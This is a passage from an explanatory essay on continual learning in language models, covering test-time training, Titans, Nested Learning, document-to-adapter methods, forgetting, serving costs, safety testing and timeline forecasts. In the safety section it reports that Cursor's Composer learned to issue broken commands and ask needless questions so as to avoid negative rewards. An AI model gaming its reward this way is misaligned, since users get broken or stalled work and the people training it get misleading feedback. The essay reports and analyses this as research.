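Cursor trains Composer on interactions with real users because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer. Sutton rejected synthetic data for a similar reason. According to daily.dev, the training led users to keep the agent's edits 2.28% more often and send 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and it cut waiting times by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and all of Cursor's customers share them. A programmer who spends a week correcting Composer changes the shared model only slightly,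 and the updated model reflects what it learned from all users combined.

Those figures are for Composer 1.5. Composer 2.5 followed in May, and Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Cursor* that it starts from the same open checkpoint as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights, so the company can evidently train models of that size.

nathom rejects monthly retraining as a "bandaid" because it improves a model's general understanding of the world but not its grasp of the present situation, such as which bug it was fixing an hour ago. That information exists only in the key-value cache. A five-hour retraining cycle doesn't answer this objection, though saved notes might cover much of what retraining misses.

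### Training while reading

Suppose a model can attend only to the last 8,000 tokens of a long novel. The earlier chapters can still influence its predictions if they have changed its weights. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, achieve this with the same exercise as in pretraining. The model reads 1,000 tokens, the computer compares its predictions with the actual text, and the weights take one step of gradient descent:

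W(i) = W(i−1) − η × (average slope of the prediction error over block i)

A text of 128,000 tokens therefore produces 128 updates. These updates change only the last quarter of the layers, and in those layers only the small ordinary network that follows attention. Each of these layers also has a second such network that never changes, which protects what the model learned in pretraining.

The starting weights matter a great deal. Ordinary pretraining optimizes the weights to predict well as they are, but here they have to predict well once the updates have begun. To simplify, suppose a model has a single weight, which should be 0 for novels and 10 for letters, and the two are equally common. A novel is long enough for the updates to move the weight all the way to 0, but a letter is so short that they move it only a tenth of the way to 10.

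Ordinary training would set the starting weight to 5, which has the lowest average squared error before any update (25). By the end of a letter, the weight has moved only to 5.5, which leaves a squared error of 4.5² = 20.25. A starting weight of 10 has a higher average squared error before any update (50), but it is already correct for letters, and the updates during a novel soon move it to 0, so the error ends at zero for both. To find this starting weight, the training program has to work out how each initial weight affects the result of all the later updates. This is meta-learning, as in section four, except that the fast process now changes weights instead of activations.

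Tandon and colleagues tested how much this preparation contributes. They removed attention from a small transformer, so that weight updates were its only memory of earlier text. Updates from ordinary starting weights barely improved its predictions. With starting weights trained for such updates, the model did almost as well as one with full attention. The experiment counts directly against a broad reading of premise 5, because the updates worked well only when training before release had prepared the weights for them.

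The largest model tested had 3 billion weights. On books of up to 128,000 tokens, it predicted the text slightly better than a transformer with full attention, and it ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. Most of its advantage in prediction came early in each book and had nearly disappeared by the end. The amount of changeable storage also mattered. In a 24-layer model, updating three layers was not enough to keep up with full attention as texts got longer, but updating six was.

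The method did very badly at recalling details. In three versions of a test that hides a code or number in 128,000 tokens of text, a model with full attention found it 99%, 86% and 64% of the time, while the updating model found it 6%, 5% and 3% of the time. The updating model's attention window covered about 6% of the text, so it probably succeeded only when the item was inside the window. A model with the same window and no updates did equally well. The updates evidently captured general features that help predict the text, but not a particular number. An AI editor that learned this way might pick up the style of Patel's show but still need to look up a guest's name in a file.

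*Titans* (2025), from Google, describes a model with a separate memory network for storing associations. For each piece of input, the model computes a key k and a value v, and the memory network M should return v when given k. Its weights change according to

S(t) = βS(t−1) − η∇‖M(k) − v‖²

M(t) = (1 − α)M(t−1) + S(t)

where M(t) stands for the memory's weights at step t. Surprising input produces a large error and so a large change. The β term carries over part of the previous change, so that whatever follows a surprise also leaves a mark, and α erases a fraction of the old contents. If α stayed at 0.01, about 37% of an old entry would remain after 100 steps and almost nothing after 1,000. The model therefore has to vary how strongly it stores and erases, and it learns how to do so before release.

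The largest version of Titans had 760 million weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that a fine-tuned version correctly answered more than 90% of questions that relied on facts scattered across a million tokens. A smaller replication, *Titans Revisited* (2025), confirmed that the memory helps when a model processes text in chunks, but found that updating it while the rest of the model stayed frozen was not enough for meaningful learning. That makes it doubtful that a developer could add such a memory to an existing model without training the two together.

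*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) presents Hope, a design that changes its weights at several speeds. It has a chain of small networks, each of which keeps its weights fixed for a set number of tokens and then updates them once, using the errors accumulated over those tokens. One network might update every few hundred tokens and another every few thousand. The faster networks adapt to new material but soon forget it, while the slower ones retain information for longer and can partly restore what the faster ones have lost. Karpathy had compared consolidation to sleep, but *Nested Learning* focuses on an earlier process, in which the brain begins to stabilise new memories soon after learning, even while a person is awake.

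For one test, they replaced the corresponding parts of Llama 3 8B with such chains and trained it on another 15 billion tokens, about a thousandth of its original training. The model then had to learn Manchu followed by Kalamang, the language from the grammar-book test in section seven. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, ordinary in-context learning lost Manchu once Kalamang was introduced, while a version with three update speeds did nearly as well as if it had studied only one language. Two languages are a short sequence, but the test meets section one's definition of continual learning, and it started from an ordinary pretrained model. A 1.3-billion-weight version of Hope trained from scratch still did worse than transformers at finding exact details.

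If the operator resets the weights after each text, these methods work more like a long context window than like learning over a career. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their changing weights can also count as the state of a recurrent network, an ambiguity that linear attention shares (section four). An operator could save the changed weights, but nobody has shown that the model would keep improving over months of work. One likely obstacle, identified by a reader of *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, is that developers train such models on books and documents, which rarely show somebody failing, getting feedback and doing better. A model trained only on books may learn to absorb a book without learning how to improve at a job.

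### Writing the change from a document

Context distillation can move a document into the weights (see section one), but each document needs its own training run. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to produce the result of such a run in a single pass.

The second network writes a LoRA adapter, a compact change to a matrix of weights W:

W′ = W + αBA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains nearly 17 million numbers. B might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so together they contain only 65,536. To train the writing network H, the researchers collect many documents with questions about each. They then adjust H to minimise

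KL( P(answer | question, document, θ) ‖ P(answer | question, θ + H(document)) )

KL measures how far the model's probabilities with the adapter and no document are from its probabilities with the document in its context. After training, H can process a document it has never seen, and the original weights θ stay unchanged.

With the adapters, Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, achieved 82.5% of the performance it had with the passage in its context. Writing an adapter took less than a second, compared with more than 100 seconds for ordinary context distillation. Charakorn and colleagues also trained H on texts of at most 256 tokens, and with its adapters the model could still recall a number hidden in 40,000 tokens, five times what it could read directly. But they suspect that an adapted model may assume every later question is about the document, which would be a serious fault in an assistant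 adapted to a thousand documents. Long documents also need larger adapters, since each additional chunk of text adds rows to A and columns to B.

By October 2026 the technique worked on a much larger model. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) applied it to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights, after doing most of the training on small models, which took less compute. With adapters for unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 63.4% without them. But it received the correct earlier tokens at every step, so this test measures how much of the text the adapter holds, not what the model can do with it. With the adapters in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), models answered questions about documents better than with earlier adapters, but not as well as with the full text in context.

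Other projects come closer to teaching a skill. Devine and colleagues describe one that turned instruction files for AI agents into adapters, and the adapters worked better than putting the same files in the context. *vSFT* (2026) uses generated adapters to let an agent update its weights repeatedly from a supervisor's conversational comments. This is an attempt to address Patel's complaint that he could not give a model high-level feedback and have it improve.

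| Method | Largest model tested | What changes in use | What earlier training supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Titans* | 760 million weights | A separate memory network | How strongly to store and erase |
| Tandon and colleagues | 3 billion | One small network in each of the last quarter of the layers | Starting weights that improve with updates |
| Behrouz and colleagues | 8 billion | Chains of small networks, at several speeds | Starting weights and the rules for updating them |
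| Charakorn and colleagues | 7 billion | An adapter | The network that writes it |
| Devine and colleagues | 284 billion | An adapter | The network that writes it |

All five systems learned before release how to change themselves. A defender of premise 5 can reply that this took a special kind of training that plain text prediction doesn't provide, and the experiment with ordinary starting weights supports that reply. But the premise then becomes a much narrower claim about what developers have so far chosen to train for, and they can choose differently.

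### Whether larger models forget less

Any lasting change also risks catastrophic forgetting. Let g_A be the slope of the error on an old task with respect to the weights, and g_B the slope for a new one. A small training step on the new task alters the error on the old one by about

−η (g_A · g_B)

If the two slopes point the same way, practising the new task improves the old one. If they point in opposite directions, the model forgets. If they are perpendicular, the step has almost no effect on the old task. Two directions chosen at random in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.1 for a hundred dimensions and 0.001 for a million. A larger network can therefore hold more lessons that barely affect each other. Real slopes are not random, so this gives only an intuition for why size might help.

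Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reports that wider networks forget less on sequences of image tasks, partly because the gradients for different tasks are closer to perpendicular. Pretrained networks forget less than networks trained from scratch, and the advantage grows with network size. A 1993 paper had already found that pretraining on related tasks reduces forgetting. Lampinen adds that forgetting is often less complete than it seems, because the early layers may still represent what the old task needs. Retraining the output layers then restores much of the ability.

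Lampinen's broadest evidence is that language models work even though developers train them in several very different stages, from web text to reinforcement learning. Heavy forgetting at each stage would ruin the result. This is a good argument about a handful of planned stages, but a weaker one about a model that keeps learning in daily use. In planned training, developers choose the data for each stage, can smooth the transition between stages, and can discard a bad version before anyone sees it. Thousands of small updates on whatever users bring could still add up to a large loss. In section seven, for instance, plain supervised training on three subjects left an 8-billion-weight model below its starting score on at least one of them.

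A model can retain what it has learned without building on it. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may understand the earlier ones better afterwards. Lampinen considers this cumulative learning the weakest point of current models. Pretraining at scale makes weight changes safer, but there is much weaker evidence that it makes each lesson help with the next.

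### Serving, corruption and safety

Besides losing the efficiency of shared batches, separate weights for each user take up space. A full copy of Llama 3 8B needs 16 gigabytes, so a thousand users would need 16 terabytes. An adapter in the style of Charakorn and colleagues, with eight rows and columns for one matrix in each of the 32 layers, would need only

32 × 8 × (14,336 + 4,096) × 2 bytes ≈ 9.4 megabytes

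per user, or 9.4 gigabytes for all thousand. The cost thus depends on how much of the network changes. It would be low for adapters and high for Hope, where nearly everything can. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* expects the first uses to be updates that many people share, or a private model that a company keeps training on its own code, documents and messages. A firm that pays a senior engineer more than $200,000 a year might find the second worthwhile.

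Experience can also teach a model the wrong thing. daily.dev reports that Composer learned to issue broken commands because doing so avoided negative rewards. It also learned to ask needless questions, which delayed edits that users might reject. Greenblatt's warning about models that judge their own work evidently also applies to judgements inferred from users' behaviour. In a shared model, an undetected fault reaches every customer with the next update. Adapters are easier to repair because an operator can remove one and leave the original model intact.

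Safety testing also becomes harder. If a set of tests takes a week, a developer who produces a new version every five hours will have 33 newer ones by the time the results arrive. In the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the researcher Stephanie Chan points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single, static model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a model trained to refuse to help with deception. The refusal depends on what the model classifies as deception, so later learning that shifts this category could make the model stop refusing in some cases, even though nobody changed the rule. According to the essay, developers will probably rely more on monitoring models in use and on limiting what later learning can change.

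In a February 2026 interview, Amodei suggested a more drastic response, that the way to make AI systems safe might be not to have them learn continually. He said fixed weights had made alignment easier, because an agent in a million different situations is still the same agent, and that continual learning would bring new alignment problems. He thought an international agreement to avoid one particular path was still unlikely, but at least not "dead on arrival". Anthropic was working on continual learning at the time, so he was not describing company policy.

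How much such an agreement would achieve depends on how much AI systems can learn without weight changes, which is disputed. If notes and long contexts can do most of what weight changes can, a ban on changing weights would sacrifice little capability, but AI systems would keep learning and their behaviour would keep drifting. What they learned would at least stay in a form that people can read. If AI systems can learn deeply on the job only by changing their weights, the ban would prevent much more learning, and companies would have much stronger reasons to break it.

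### Released systems in late 2026

Cursor's five-hour cycle is the clearest case of a widely used language model whose weights change because of how people use it. In section two, Javed gave the company's autocomplete model as another. Outside language models, Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual learning feature that the machine-vision company MVTec introduced in June, which lets image-recognition software adapt to changes on a production line. On December 5, Benchmark.pl's *AI potrafi poprawić samą siebie. To może zmienić przyszłość sztucznej inteligencji* (2026) reported on another research model, an open language model that analyses its own errors and modifies its own parameters.

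No leading laboratory appears to have announced a general-purpose assistant that updates its weights separately for each user. Anthropic promises that each model identifier refers to one fixed snapshot, so Claude cannot work this way under its current identifiers. The serving costs and the testing problem are enough to explain why no such assistant has been announced, so its absence is weak evidence that the methods would fail.

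### When people expect it

Patel explained his even odds on 2032 in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. GPT-1 was then about seven years old, and he thought another seven years gave researchers plenty of time to find a way for models to learn on the job. He also thought a breakthrough in any given year would become less likely after 2030, when companies could no longer keep multiplying the computing power they use for training.

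A reply under the essay put the even-odds date at the end of 2028. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* identifies its author as Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario. He agreed with most of Patel's account and called continual learning their only serious disagreement. Kokotajlo expected AI to surpass the best human programmers in early 2028 and then speed up AI research, so that ideas that had seemed likely to arrive in 2032 would arrive later in 2028.

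Both men expected continual learning to require a new method, and they disagreed about how fast research would go. Their disagreement doesn't depend on whether continual learning is a special kind of barrier. Evidence about automated research is therefore directly relevant to it. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. That makes Kokotajlo's date more plausible, though by Greenblatt's estimate the acceleration it relies on is still less likely than not.

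Patel was more specific in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, predicting that labs would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. That puts the likely date in the first half of the 2030s, close to his earlier estimate. Composer's updates fit the first part of the prediction fairly well, although they are not called continual learning.

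Others expected a shorter wait. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was inclined to bet on a date before 2032, and guessed that the solution would need a technique about as significant as the one behind reasoning models. The same post quotes Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who put a high probability on longer timelines for AI in general but thought this limitation looked like one that would hold until somebody found a "magic trick". Both comments imply that solving continual learning will take more than scale, and that a single new idea might be enough.

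Amodei gave the earliest date. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, he saw a good chance of a solution within a year or two, or by early 2028 at the latest. He gave only even odds to his forecast of one to three years for the video editor, but was at least 95% confident of it within ten. One idea he mentioned was simply to make the context longer, which he described as an engineering problem rather than a research one. Developers would have to train models on longer contexts and store much larger key-value caches.

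Patel objected that context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and then stayed roughly there, and that users reported worse results when they filled the window. Amodei answered that quality can fall when a company trains a model on short contexts and then offers longer ones. Faster research would not settle this disagreement, which is about what kind of change is necessary. Amodei's forecast can come true with frozen weights and a context of ten or a hundred million tokens. If Byrnes is right that a frozen network can't build new concepts on top of one another, a context of that size would still not achieve part of what Patel predicted for 2032.
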